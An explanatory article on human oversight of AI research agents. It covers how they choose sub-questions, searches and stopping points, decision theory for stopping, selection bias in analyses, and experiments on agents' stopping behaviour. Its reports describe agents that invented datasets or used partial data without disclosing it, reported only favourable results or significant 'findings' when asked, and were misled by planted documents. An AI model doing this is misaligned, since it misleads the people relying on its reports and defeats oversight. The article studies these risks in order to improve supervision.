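# Human oversight of AI research agents that choose their own sub-questions, search paths and stopping points

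## How research agents work and where people can step in

A research agent is an AI system that uses tools over many steps to answer a question or carry out a study, choosing each step based on what it has found so far. A large language model, a program that learned from huge amounts of text to write and reason in words, decides when to use the tools, which are mostly ordinary ones such as a search engine, a web browser or a program that runs code. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) defines such agents by whether, within at least one stage of the research, "the system, not a human, selects the next action".

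A chatbot that answers once writes its reply from what the model learned in training and does not choose a next action. Some chatbots fetch a few documents first, but Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep Research* that the model then passively consumes whatever came back. If the documents don't help answer the question, it does not search for others.

*Building effective agents*, a guide from the AI developer Anthropic, defines a workflow as software that may call a language model many times but follows steps a programmer set in advance. It keeps the word "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process. A workflow for school attendance might always fetch a district's spreadsheet, compute averages and write a paragraph. If one year is missing from the spreadsheet, the workflow crashes or continues without it. An agent might find the missing year in a state database,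 switch to another measure of attendance, or leave the year out, whereas a human assistant would probably have asked somebody what to do.

Developers give agents this freedom because, as Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* explains, each finding in open-ended research changes what is worth looking at next, so nobody can predict the steps. But this freedom also gives people fewer chances to object to an agent's choices.

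### The loop, step by step

The basic mechanism is short enough to write down. *AgentIR* (2026), a paper on search tools for these agents, describes it as a repeated turn. At turn *t* the model reads the history *H*<sub>*t*−1</sub> of everything so far and produces some reasoning *τ*<sub>*t*</sub> and an action *a*<sub>*t*</sub>:

*τ*<sub>*t*</sub>, *a*<sub>*t*</sub> ~ *π*( · | *H*<sub>*t*−1</sub>)

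Here *π* is the model's policy, meaning the probability that it produces each possible continuation. The action is either a search, whose results are added to the history, or a final answer, which ends the run. A run is one complete attempt, from the user's request to the final report. In this description, a person's only role is to write the question.

Suppose a school district official asks an agent whether the district's free breakfast programme improved attendance. The agent first has to interpret the question. It could measure average daily attendance or count the pupils who miss a tenth of the year, and the average may barely move while that count falls sharply. It also has to choose whether to compare attendance with the year before or with schools that had no free breakfasts. The agent can settle on one reading without mentioning the others.

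The agent then divides the question into sub-questions, a step called decomposition. In the breakfast example, these include when each school started serving breakfast, what attendance was before and after, and what studies elsewhere have found. In Anthropic's system, a lead agent divides the question and assigns the parts to subagents, which are further copies of a model that work in parallel. Vague instructions caused problems early on. When subagents were told to research "the semiconductor shortage", one explored the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Omissions are harder to notice than duplicates. If the breakfast agent leaves out the sub-question of whether the district changed how it records absences that year, later steps may not raise it.

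The agent now searches, or downloads data and runs an analysis. It chooses the queries and which pages to open. If it analyzes data, it also chooses the specification, which is the full set of choices about the outcome, sample, controls and statistical model. These choices can be systematically biased. Human testers at Anthropic noticed that early agents kept picking content farms, sites written to rank high in search engines, over lower-ranked academic papers. In the school example, an agent might pick a catering company's success story over a university's evaluation.

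The agent has to judge each result, including whether the source is reliable, whether the number is plausible, and whether a study of rural schools applies to a city district. It then continues, retries or changes path. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, trained its product to do this with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that leads to success on practice tasks. *Introducing deep research* (2025) reports that the model learned to backtrack and to react to what it found. Retrying is harmless after a broken link, but suppose that a first comparison of schools shows no effect and a second one, without the smallest schools, shows a gain. The agent then has to treat the first result as either a finding or a failed attempt, and the official may never learn that there was a choice.

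At some point the agent judges that it has enough evidence to answer. Google's *Gemini Deep Research* says the model decides this itself, balancing thoroughness against computation and the user's waiting time. Google's developer guide, *Gemini Deep Research agent*, gives about 80 searches as typical and up to about 160 for the more thorough version. The harness, the ordinary software around the model that runs its tools and sets limits, ends any run at 60 minutes. Engineers chose that limit, but the model decides case by case whether to stop sooner, without a written rule.

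Agents can stop searching too late or too early. Anthropic's early agents kept searching after they had enough results, and scoured the web for sources that did not exist. *Don't Stop Early* (2026), which presents a research system for businesses, lists stopping too early as a recurring fault of simpler designs. Its remedy is to write down, before each research step, what evidence would be enough for that step. *SearchArt* (2026), a technical report from Huawei Cloud, warns that poor training signals may also teach a model to answer before it has gathered enough evidence.

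Last, the agent writes the report, choosing which findings to include, how firmly to word them, and whether to mention the abandoned comparison. At launch, OpenAI acknowledged that its product often failed to convey uncertainty accurately.

The table sets out the loop for the breakfast question. What a person sees differs between products, so the last column describes common arrangements.

| Step | What a person could once decide | What the agent now decides | What the person still sees |
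|---|---|---|---|
| Interpret the question | Which measure of attendance, which schools, compared with what | The reading it will work from | The plan, if the product shows one |
| Decompose it | Which sub-questions to assign, and which to leave out | The list of sub-questions and their order | The plan, but not the sub-questions that never made the list |
| Search or run an analysis | Which archives and data to use, and which specification | Queries, pages, data and specification | A shortened feed of searches and sites |
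| Judge the result | Whether to trust a source or query a number | How much weight each finding gets | Summaries of the agent's reasoning, where the product offers them |
| Retry or change path | Whether "no effect" settles the matter | Which results to pursue, repair or drop | Little, unless someone keeps and reads the full record |
| Judge sufficiency | Whether to ask for another week of work | When to stop, within the limits of the harness | That the run has ended |
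| Write the report | What to include and how firmly to put it | Selection, emphasis and stated confidence | The finished text and its citations |

The feed in the third row can give very little detail. In *InterDeepResearch* (2026), a user of OpenAI's product said the display showed a search on some topic, then a web page, and very little else. Participants in the study found it hard to spot problems or chances to intervene from such displays.

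Checking one run gives limited assurance about the next. Anthropic found that agents that start from the same point may take completely different valid paths. For example, one might search three sources while another searches ten.

### Before, during and after a run

An intervention point is a moment in a run when a person can both see a choice and change it. This excludes a live feed of searches that no one can interrupt, and a stop button with no view of what the agent is doing.

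Before the run, a person can write the brief and, in some products, approve the plan. Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps* describes the consumer version, in which Gemini drafts a research plan and the user can edit it before starting the research. The user can then leave the chat while the agent works. Developers who build on the same agent can revise the plan with it over several rounds before approving it. But Google leaves plan review and summaries of the agent's reasoning off by default for these developers, so unless they turn plan review on, the agent goes from question to report without stopping for approval.

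Instructions can steer an agent more than their author intends. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) lists every human intervention in a long programme in which an agent devised and tested neural-network designs. The researchers gave the agent a brief, told it to favour structural ideas when progress stalled, and made it reread its whole research log at the start of each session. Later they demanded bolder hypotheses and added five example directions. They did not require the agent to follow any of the five, but its later hypotheses included adaptations of all of them.

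During a run, a person can step in in three main ways. They can be required to approve individual steps before the agent takes them (action approval), they can interrupt the agent, or they can answer its questions. Action approval fits badly with the pace of the work. A typical run of Google's agent makes about 80 searches, and most runs finish within 20 minutes, so a person who approved every search would get a request about every 15 seconds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve each action in long chains. It recommends human decisions at defined intervention points, along with monitoring, batch review and help from other AI systems.

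Commercial products were late to let users interrupt a run. OpenAI's deep research originally gave users a sidebar to watch, and since February 2026 they can also interrupt a run and add instructions or sources. Participants in *InterDeepResearch* did not have that option, so they had to wait for the final report, send a follow-up request and wait through another long run. Researchers have since built interfaces for steering a run midway. In the multi-agent system that Anthropic described, however, the lead agent could not steer its subagents while they worked, so a user's correction would presumably also have had to wait until they finished.

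Having the agent ask questions seems the least tiring arrangement for the person, who does not have to watch it work. It depends on the agent recognising when it is unsure, and may also depend on other software. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes a design in which the agent's request goes to an orchestrator, a coordinating program that decides whether to pass it on to a human.

Human interventions are often less technical than one might expect. *When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap* (2026) is a case study of agents that developed algorithms for chip-design software. At one point the researchers rejected restrictions that made a theorem easy to prove but abandoned the problem they cared about. This preserved the original question without supplying a solution. In four of the 16 intervention episodes they selected from another part of the project, the researchers cut back reviews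 and procedures that had crowded out the research. One of their own technical suggestions brought no improvement, so human intervention does not guarantee a better path.

After the run, a person can read the report or the trace, which records the searches, tool calls, code, results and stated reasons. The trace matters most when something is missing from the report. Users complained to Anthropic that agents were "not finding obvious information", and the engineers could not tell whether bad queries, poor sources or broken tools were to blame until they recorded full traces. Outsiders often have no such record. Of the 24 working research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with public code, but only 38% came with the execution traces or random seeds (the starting values that fix a program's chance choices) needed to reproduce a run. By this stage, the person can only accept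 the result, reject it or order another run. Another run is cheap for web research, at an estimated one to three dollars for Google's standard version, but not for a study that took weeks.

### From deep research products to teams of agents

Automated research is older than language models. The "Robot Scientist" of 2004 formed hypotheses about yeast genes, ran the experiments and interpreted the results, and its successor Adam had made new discoveries by 2009. Ding and colleagues point out that these machines logged their hypotheses and the origin of each claim in machine-readable form, so people could audit the work afterwards. Agents built on language models can take on far more varied questions, but they do not keep such records by default.

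Google launched its Deep Research product in December 2024 and OpenAI followed in February 2025, with runs of 5 to 30 minutes and an invitation to do something else in the meantime. Over the next year, users became more removed from the runs. *Deep Research Max* (Haas and Tadepalli, 2026) presents a Google agent suited to scheduled overnight jobs that have reports ready for an analyst by morning. Users can review the agent's plan and view its reasoning live, but an overnight job is not really designed for someone to watch.

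AI scientist systems go further, carrying out whole studies from the hypothesis through the experiments to the written paper. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) traces the shift to The AI Scientist, a 2024 system that produced papers for roughly $15 each. A later system, FARS, wrote 100 papers in 228 hours. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) describes two systems, Carl and Zochi, that cannot proceed until human experts have verified their output at three checkpoints: before the experiments, before the write-up and after it. Another system, Agent Laboratory, accepts feedback at any stage. The number of intervention points therefore depends partly on the system's designers.

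In 2026, teams of AI agents worked on famous mathematical problems. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, describe how an Anthropic employee with no mathematical training asked a model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis and left every mathematical choice to it. The model generated more than 600 initial ideas, coordinated about sixty subagents and proved a substantial partial result. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that about ten thousand of its agents had taken 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force. Converting the proof into a computer-checkable form and checking it took another 17 hours.

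Gusev and Bernal Neira also ran their own teams of agents on commercially available models. They gave the agents a scope, papers and tools, but no scientific ideas, and a standing instruction to make real progress and not to stop. Within weeks the agents had produced output that would take the two researchers months to review. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. However, under an order never to stop, the agent no longer decides when the work is sufficient, and nobody else is assigned to decide, while unread findings add to the backlog.

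### Preventing harm and ensuring sound inquiry

People supervise agents both to prevent harmful actions, such as deleting files or leaking confidential data, and to make sure the agent investigates the right things and reaches a conclusion that the evidence supports. *Agent-Native Applications* similarly distinguishes oversight of high-stakes or irreversible actions from human input that resolves an ambiguity before the agent wastes effort on the wrong path.

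Methods that serve the first purpose can fail to serve the second. The *Singapore Consensus* proposes matching the degree of human intervention to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action. This is sensible for deletions and payments, but a web search would prompt little intervention under these criteria, and a search that the agent never makes would not come up for approval at all.

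The breakfast agent could stay within its permissions and still mislead the district. It reads public web pages and analyses a copy of public data. It finds that attendance rose after the programme began, reads a favourable evaluation from the catering company, and judges this evidence to be enough. It never checks the schools without free breakfasts, where attendance rose just as much after a mild flu season. A supervisor who approved each step would have had no reason to refuse any.

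Luo and colleagues saw something close to this in experiments on Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Neither system used the test data during training, and the researchers found no sign that either deliberately misused performance measures. Yet both sometimes invented datasets or used only part of the data provided, without documenting it in the finished papers. Both also used test scores to choose which experiments to report, which favours lucky results over sound ones. These systems date from 2025, and a better model may well document its data more carefully, but it would not remove this bias if the harness still selected results by test score.

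The two purposes also compete for the same people's time. *Agent-Native Applications* warns that reviews get worse when approval requests are too frequent or rushed. A supervisor who has spent the afternoon approving harmless searches has less attention left to ask why the agent never looked at the other schools.

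## What theory says about letting the searcher choose its path and stopping point

The breakfast agent stopped once it had found a rise in attendance and a favourable evaluation from the catering company. To judge whether it stopped too soon, we need a description of search that treats stopping as a choice, and a standard for what makes that choice good. Statistics and decision theory offer both, and much of the relevant work is older than language models.

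### A search that ends itself

*DRNoise* (2026), a test of how research agents cope with misleading documents, includes a compact model of such a search. As in the loop described earlier, a policy *π* picks each action from the history so far, but here the only actions are another query and "stop". When the agent stops, after *T* searches, a separate answer rule *ρ* turns the history *H*<sub>*T*</sub> into an answer *â*:

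*â* ~ *ρ*( · | *H*<sub>*T*</sub>), with *T* ≤ *B*

Here *B* is the budget, the largest number of searches that the harness allows. The model keeps the decision to stop apart from the use of the evidence, because an agent can fail at either. Suppose that a false claim has turned up and that records elsewhere refute it. If *r* is the probability that the agent finds the refutation before it stops, then the probability that it gives the false answer is

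*d* = (1 − *r*)*δ*<sub>0</sub> + *rδ*<sub>1</sub>

where *δ*<sub>0</sub> is the chance of the false answer without the refutation and *δ*<sub>1</sub> the chance with it. Take *r* = 0.6, *δ*<sub>0</sub> = 0.9 and *δ*<sub>1</sub> = 0.1. The agent then gives the false answer 42% of the time. If it never again misread a refutation it had found, the figure would fall only to 36%, since most of the errors come from searches that ended too early.

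A bigger budget may not help either. Suppose the refutation takes *m* more searches to assemble and, before each one, the agent has a chance *s* of accepting the false claim and stopping. The probability that it gives the false answer is 1 − (1 − *s*)<sup>*m*</sup>. For *s* = 0.2 and *m* = 5, that is 67%, whether the budget is 10 searches or 10,000. The same agent could score perfectly on questions where nobody has planted a false claim, so a good record on those questions does not rule out this failure.

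The experiments in *DRNoise* produced failures of this kind. In one of the 100 tasks, an agent must identify the supplier that held a current safety certificate on a given date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No document states the answer, but the agent can work it out by combining supplier lists, certificate entries and shipping records. A second version of each task keeps the original records and adds one ordinary-looking document that gives a wrong answer, such as a short trade review naming the wrong supplier. Four models answered 82% to 96% of the original tasks correctly, but their accuracy fell by 66 to 88 percentage points on the second version. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, cut its average number of searches from 7.1 to 4.5, and the share of its runs that retrieved a complete chain of records fell from 45% to 16%.

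When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 all the records at once, along with the false document, it answered 91 of 100 tasks correctly. It could evidently reconcile the evidence when it did not have to decide how much to collect. Early stopping was only part of the problem, because in some runs the agent repeated the false answer even after retrieving a document that refuted it. A general instruction to verify answers raised the score on the misleading version from 12 to 28 out of 100. A specific warning about summaries that directly state an answer raised the score to 67, but a user would have to know about the trap to write that warning.

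### When one more search is worth its cost

The basic rule for stopping compares a benefit with a cost. An agent should continue while

*q* × *L* > *c*

where *q* is the chance that one more search corrects an error, *L* is what the error would cost, and *c* is the cost of the search. If *q* is 0.1 and a search costs 1, an error cost of 20 makes the search worth 2, so the agent should continue. An error cost of 5 makes it worth 0.5, so the agent should stop. The evidence is identical in the two cases.

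The chance *q* changes as the search goes on, since every failure makes it less likely that there is anything to find. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, give a formula for this. If a useful record exists with probability *p*, and each search finds an existing record with probability *α*, then after *k* failures the next search succeeds with probability

*q*(*k*) = *pα*(1 − *α*)<sup>*k*</sup> / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *α*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

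Suppose that there is an even chance that some record would overturn the breakfast report, for instance one showing that the district changed how it counts absences. Suppose also that each search has an even chance of finding the record if it exists. With searches costing 1 each, the rule gives:

| Failed searches so far | Chance that the next one succeeds | Value if an error costs 20 | Value if an error costs 5 |
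|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 5.0 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 3.3 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 1.1 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.6 | 0.15 |

If its searches find nothing, an agent that sets the penalty for an error at 5 stops after one search, and an agent that sets it at 20 stops after four. The stopping point therefore depends on how much the agent assumes the user minds being wrong. An official who wants a line for a newsletter and one who is about to cancel the programme could type the same question, and unless they say what is at stake, the agent has to guess.

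Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, tested rules of this type on patent searches, where a single earlier document can show that an invention is not new. With one set of prices, their simplest rule read 3.4 documents on average and reached the right decision in 89% of cases. A method designed to find a fixed share of all relevant documents read 2,148 and was always right. The extra reading is worthwhile only if a wrong decision costs more than reading about 20,000 documents, which may well be true of a valuable drug patent but surely not of most patents. The researchers set the prices themselves, whereas users of research agents usually set none.

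A known weakness of the rule is that it looks only one search ahead. Suppose the agent would change its conclusion only if it had both the other schools' attendance figures and the dates of the flu season. Neither search is worth anything alone, so an agent following the rule stops. But if the two together have a one-in-five chance of correcting an error that costs 20, they are worth 4 and cost 2. In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) proved that the best possible policy continues whenever the one-step rule does, but may also continue when the rule would stop, so the rule tends to stop too early. According to *Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations* (2026), the rule is optimal when the value of a further search, once below its cost, can never rise above it again. Fletcher and Stevenson avoided the problem by judging documents in batches, which generally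 did better than judging them one at a time in medical reviews, where evidence builds up study by study.

There is also an upper limit on the average length of an optimal search. Hay and colleagues showed that it cannot exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of a search. In the table's example, an even chance of an error costing 20 makes certainty worth 10, so an ideal agent would average no more than 10 searches. An overseer could apply this check without knowing how the agent works, although single runs can reasonably go on for longer. Actual agents may not follow any such rule. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that they rarely act on their own judgements of the evidence when deciding whether to stop.

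### What selection does to evidence

So far the agent has only chosen when to stop looking. An agent that analyses data also chooses which result to report, and this changes what the result is worth. Researchers commonly summarise a result by its p-value, the probability of data at least this striking if there were no real effect. By convention they call a result significant if the p-value is 0.05 or less, so a single test of a non-existent effect gives a false positive 5% of the time. If an agent runs *k* independent tests and there is nothing to find, the chance of at least one false positive is

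1 − 0.95<sup>*k*</sup>

If free breakfasts have no effect, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% significance level is 40% for 10 independent tests and 64% for 20. An agent that runs 20 tests and reports only its best result could therefore find an "effect" more often than not.

However, tests on one dataset are not independent. Ten analyses of the breakfast programme would use mostly the same pupils on the same days, so a chance rise in attendance would show up in many of them. If all ten always agreed, they would amount to one test with a 5% error rate. The true error rate usually lies between 5% and 40%, and nobody can calculate it without knowing which analyses the agent tried or would have tried.

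Repeating the same test as data come in also raises the false-positive rate. Suppose the agent tests for a difference after each of five equal batches of attendance records and stops at the first significant result. Its false-positive rate rises to about 14%, even though it uses one specification throughout. This is lower than the 23% for five independent tests because each look includes all the earlier data. With no limit on the number of looks, a significant result is bound to appear eventually.

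An agent can distort the evidence without running many tests. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) describes an agent that chooses between two analyses. It reports the first with probability 1 − *p*, where *p* is that analysis's p-value, and otherwise reports the second, so it favours the first when the first looks good. When there is no real effect, it reports the first analysis half the time, and that analysis is both reported and significant in 4.875% of datasets. When a reader sees the first analysis reported, the chance of a false positive is therefore 9.75% (4.875% divided by one half), nearly twice the advertised 5%. This can happen without the agent intending it, because the data's influence on the choice is enough. In simulations with no true effects, four current agents were asked for a compelling finding and reported significant results between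 54% and 98% of the time.

Gunsilius and colleagues also propose a correction, which exploits the fact that an agent, unlike a human analyst, can start again with no memory of the first attempt. They rerun it on random subsets of the data and count how often it picks the same analysis when that analysis looks favourable and when it does not. The p-value is then multiplied by

*λ* = (chance of choosing this analysis when it looks at least this good) / (overall chance of choosing it)

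In the two-analysis example, *λ* is 0.975/0.5 = 1.95, which turns a p-value of 0.05 into 0.0975. (The m-value, from *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), instead compares a result with the results of other runs on the same data.) The *λ* correction works only if the agent describes its own analysis accurately and returns to the same analysis reasonably often. A request to "find me something interesting" makes that unlikely. The correction also doesn't account for anything the human did, such as rewording the prompt after a disappointing answer.

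### Whether the stopping rule matters at all

Many statisticians reject part of this reasoning. *Differences Among Noninformative Stopping Rules Are Often Relevant to Bayesian Decisions* (Gandenberger, 2017) illustrates the dispute with two scientists who test the same drug. One stops when the data favour the drug to a set degree or her money runs out. The other fixes the number of patients in advance. They happen to treat the same patients and see the same outcomes. It seems odd that identical data should support different conclusions because of what one scientist would have done if the patients had fared worse.

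The mathematics supports this intuition for Bayesians, who start with a prior probability for each hypothesis and update it on the data. Let *θ* be the drug's true effect. The probability of seeing outcomes *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*N*</sub> and then stopping is the probability of those outcomes given *θ*, multiplied by the probability that the scientist went on after each earlier outcome and stopped after the last. Her decisions depend on *θ* only through the outcomes she has seen, so the second factor is the same for every value of *θ* and cancels in Bayes' rule. This is a consequence of the likelihood principle, which holds that data bear on a hypothesis only through their probability under that hypothesis. The statistician Jimmie Savage, quoted in *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018), at first thought it a scandal that anyone in the profession could propose ignoring stopping rules,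 but later found it hard to believe that anyone resisted the idea.

Both sides can accept the 14% figure because it describes how often a procedure goes wrong over many uses, while the Bayesian calculation concerns what to believe after seeing a particular set of data. How far the Bayesian reply applies to a research agent depends on what the agent did and disclosed.

Bayesian protection against optional stopping works best for an agent that fixed its analysis in advance, chose only when to stop, and reported all its data. Even then, the prior matters. *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) showed by simulation that the protection can break down with the default priors most people use, because these are chosen for convenience and do not express anyone's actual beliefs. An agent that runs a standard Bayesian test from a software package would presumably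 use one of these priors.

The cancellation also fails if the reader suspects there are other data. In Gandenberger's example, a regulator thinks the first scientist may have run an unreported pilot study, and that she would have risked a biased stopping rule only if the pilot had gone badly. Her choice of rule is then evidence about the drug. A district official who receives a finished report without the trace is in much the same position.

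Selection among analyses is harder to justify, though some Bayesians argue that it makes no difference either. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) quotes the statistician Philip Dawid's argument that conclusions that already take all the data into account are the same whether someone chose the question before or after seeing the data. But a reader who sees one specification out of ten has not taken all the data into account. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) shows that even a Bayesian needs a correction when someone repeatedly tests the same unknown quantity and reports only the promising results. An agent that keeps reanalysing one breakfast programme is close to that case. The likelihood principle could still help a reader who has the full trace and weighs every analysis in it, but it does not justify an agent withholding those analyses.

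Gandenberger adds a reason for overseers to care about stopping rules even if they fully accept the Bayesian argument. A regulator who announces what evidence is enough for approval influences how scientists run their trials. He proves that it can be rational to demand stronger evidence from trials that stop once the data are favourable, when the expected harm from the extra false approvals such trials would bring exceeds the expected benefit from the extra correct ones. The argument seems to carry over to developers who reward agents in training for findings that a grader accepts, since training also reinforces whatever search habits produce those findings.

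### The arithmetic of approval

One response to the ways an agent's choices can mislead is to have a person approve every step. The setup in *DRNoise* allows a rough estimate of how long this would take. Each search returned five documents, cut to 512 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). That is 2,560 tokens, or about 1,900 words, which takes eight minutes to read at 240 words a minute. The average run of 7.1 searches would need nearly an hour of reading, and a run that used the full allowance of 100 would need more than 13 hours. If the 80 searches in a typical run of Google's agent returned as much text, the supervisor would need almost 11 hours to follow 20 minutes of work. Approving the queries without reading the results would take seconds, but the supervisor could not tell whether each query was a sensible response to the last result.

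People also increasingly run several agents at once. In the model of Wang and colleagues, each agent can search for missing information, ask the one human they all share, or do other work in the meantime. Whether an agent should ask depends on more than its own uncertainty. A question the agent could have answered itself may delay another agent's question that only the human can answer, and no ranking based on each agent separately is optimal. In simulations, a policy that accounted for how pairs of tasks delay each other cut total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules for when to ask. The model assumes that the human always answers correctly, which is optimistic for someone who has already answered dozens of questions that day.

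More reading time would not solve the problem, because every step can be sound even when the selection of steps is not. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (Ashton, 2026) gives an illustrative case in which an analyst uses an AI assistant to find out whether a health insurer's new approval policy reduced unnecessary scans. A simple before-and-after comparison shows a 3% fall, which is not significant. Adjusting for age and sex gives a 5% fall (p = 0.08). Leaving out emergency scans, which the policy did not cover, gives 7% (p = 0.03). Keeping only patients who were enrolled throughout gives 9% (p = 0.01), and the team reports this last figure.

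A supervisor would have approved each change, since each has a defensible reason behind it. But the analyst only needed those reasons while the results were disappointing. If the first comparison had shown a 9% fall, the analyst might have stopped there and left the emergency scans in. No single step contains this fault, so a supervisor who inspects the steps one at a time, or inspects a random tenth of them, won't find it.

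Ashton's remedy is that before the AI runs anything, the analyst names one main specification, states what result would make them distrust the answer, and promises to disclose every specification they try. This replaces dozens of approvals with one, which a busy person might actually read. It also makes agents less useful, as Gunsilius and colleagues point out, because an agent that must follow a complete plan cannot respond to what it finds. A looser version would let the agent explore freely but mark everything outside the plan as exploratory.

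### When the path matters less

An agent's search path needs much less supervision when someone can check the result without knowing how the agent reached it. The clearest case is a formal proof. A proof checker is a program that tests whether each line follows from the axioms and earlier lines by fixed rules. Its output is the same whether the proof came from a single attempt or, as with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, from about ten thousand agents.

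The formula for multiple tests explains the difference. If a check wrongly accepts a bad result with probability *f*, and an agent submits *k* independent bad attempts, at least one gets through with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>. A significance test has *f* = 0.05, so ten attempts give a 40% chance that at least one gets through. For a correct proof checker, *f* is zero, so the probability stays zero however many attempts the agent makes. Tests for ordinary software fall in between. If a set of tests lets through one faulty program in a thousand, an agent that makes a thousand independent faulty attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one past it.

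Even a perfect proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the stated theorem. It would have accepted a proof of the easier theorem that the researchers on the chip-design project rejected as irrelevant. So a person still has to read the statement, though this is far less work than reading the search that led to the proof.

Data analysis has no equivalent of a proof checker. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) argue that repeated attempts improve software because each failed test rules something out, while repeated analyses of one dataset mostly add more plausible explanations. They gave two agents the same US health survey and opposite goals. One agent found that people with more vitamin D had slightly fewer symptoms of depression (p = 0.0006), while the other found no association (p = 0.855). Both had instructions to use defensible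 methods, and reanalysing the survey would not settle which was right.

The district could do this with new data, by fixing whichever specification the agent chose and applying it once to next year's attendance. If breakfasts made no difference, that test would give a false positive 5% of the time, however many analyses the agent had tried before. But the district would have to wait a year for the answer, and it may need to set its budget in the spring. It could instead hide part of the existing data from the agent and use that for the test, though the agent would then have less data to work with. Neither method helps with the part of the report that summarises studies from elsewhere, where the most likely fault is the omission of a study that the agent never looked for.

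## Experiments on when agents stop searching

An agent that weighs whether another search is worth running should become more likely to stop each time a search finds nothing. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (October 2026) tested this by giving agents a deliberately broken search tool.

The agents answered questions that take two facts to solve, such as the birthplace of the person who directed a particular film. Each question came with ten short paragraphs, two of which held the facts. The agent could take up to eight actions, each of which was to search the paragraphs, look up a keyword or give its answer. When the tool failed, it returned a paragraph from a different question. Depending on the run, the tool failed every time, recovered after one, two or three failures, failed from the third result onwards, or worked normally. An agent would therefore do badly if it always gave up at the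 first useless result or never gave up at all.

After each result, the researchers asked a copy of the conversation whether that result had been useful, so the question could not affect the original run. Agents called the broken tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Four of the five models with a complete record called a paragraph containing one of the facts useful 77% to 98% of the time when they first found it, so they weren't just dismissing every result.

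Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. On the rest, they kept searching until they ran out of actions, which counted as a failure. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, got five useless results in a row on 284 questions and answered only one of them on its own. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right from memory.

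The agents may have continued because they expected the tool to recover. The researchers asked three models to estimate their chance of success if they continued and if they answered immediately. One model overrated continuing. The other two seldom answered even when their own estimates favoured it. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, for example, answered at 32 of 595 such points. Answering would have been the better choice for all three models. After five useless results, answering succeeded 15% to 17% of the time, while continuing succeeded at most 7% of the time.

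### Measuring what an agent responds to

A success rate cannot show why an agent stopped. Suppose one agent always answers on its sixth action, another always answers on its last allowed action, and a third answers after five useless results. All three could get the same score, but they would behave differently if the budget doubled or the tool started working again. Finding that agents stop more often after more failures does not show that they respond to the failures, because failures accumulate as a run goes on. An agent that becomes more likely to answer over time, whatever it finds, would produce the same pattern.

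The researchers' measure, the time-matched contrast Δ, therefore compares decisions at the same step. Take an agent that has seen five results. In one run it judged all five useless. In another it judged the second one useful and the three after it useless. If the agent stops because useless results have piled up, it should answer more often in the first run. Let *a*<sub>*t*</sub> be the share of decisions to answer after *t* results when the agent judged every result useless, and *b*<sub>*t*</sub> the share when it judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. Then

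Δ = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *w*<sub>*t*</sub>(*a*<sub>*t*</sub> − *b*<sub>*t*</sub>) / Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *w*<sub>*t*</sub>

for *t* from 3 to 6, where the weight *w*<sub>*t*</sub> is larger for steps with more decisions of both kinds. The measure leaves out the final action, when any agent has a reason to answer. On simulated agents, Δ was zero for those that stopped at a fixed step or at the deadline, and +0.38 for one that stopped after five useless results in a row.

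Real agents without help scored below zero. The four open-weight models scored from −0.11 to −0.02, so they were slightly more likely to stop if they had seen something useful earlier. That could be sensible, because an agent that has found one of the two facts has more evidence for an answer, so the researchers controlled for this statistically. For the three smaller models, each further useless result then lowered the chance of answering by one or two percentage points, when it should have raised it.

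### Why only enforcement worked

The researchers then tried to correct the agents' behaviour, mostly by changing the prompt. The table gives Δ for the open models and the success rates of two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B from the Chinese company Alibaba, averaged over the six ways the tool could behave. The number before the "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

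| Change | Δ across the open models | Success, Qwen2.5-7B | Success, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.11 to −0.02 | 19% | 45% |
| Permission to answer from memory | −0.32 to +0.01 | 21% | 42% |
| Stated budget with a countdown | −0.20 to 0.00 | 33% | 46% |
| Stopping rule written in the prompt | −0.31 to +0.09 | 21% | 44% |
| Price per search | −0.19 to +0.09 | 33% | 46% |
| Running count of useless results | −0.24 to −0.14 | 36% | 43% |
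| Stopping rule enforced by the harness | +0.33 to +0.37 | 24% | 47% |

Permission to answer from memory made little difference to two of the smaller models. Qwen3-8B stopped searching earlier, but without regard to the evidence. When the tool was set to recover after three failures, Qwen3-8B answered 55% of questions before seeing any real results.

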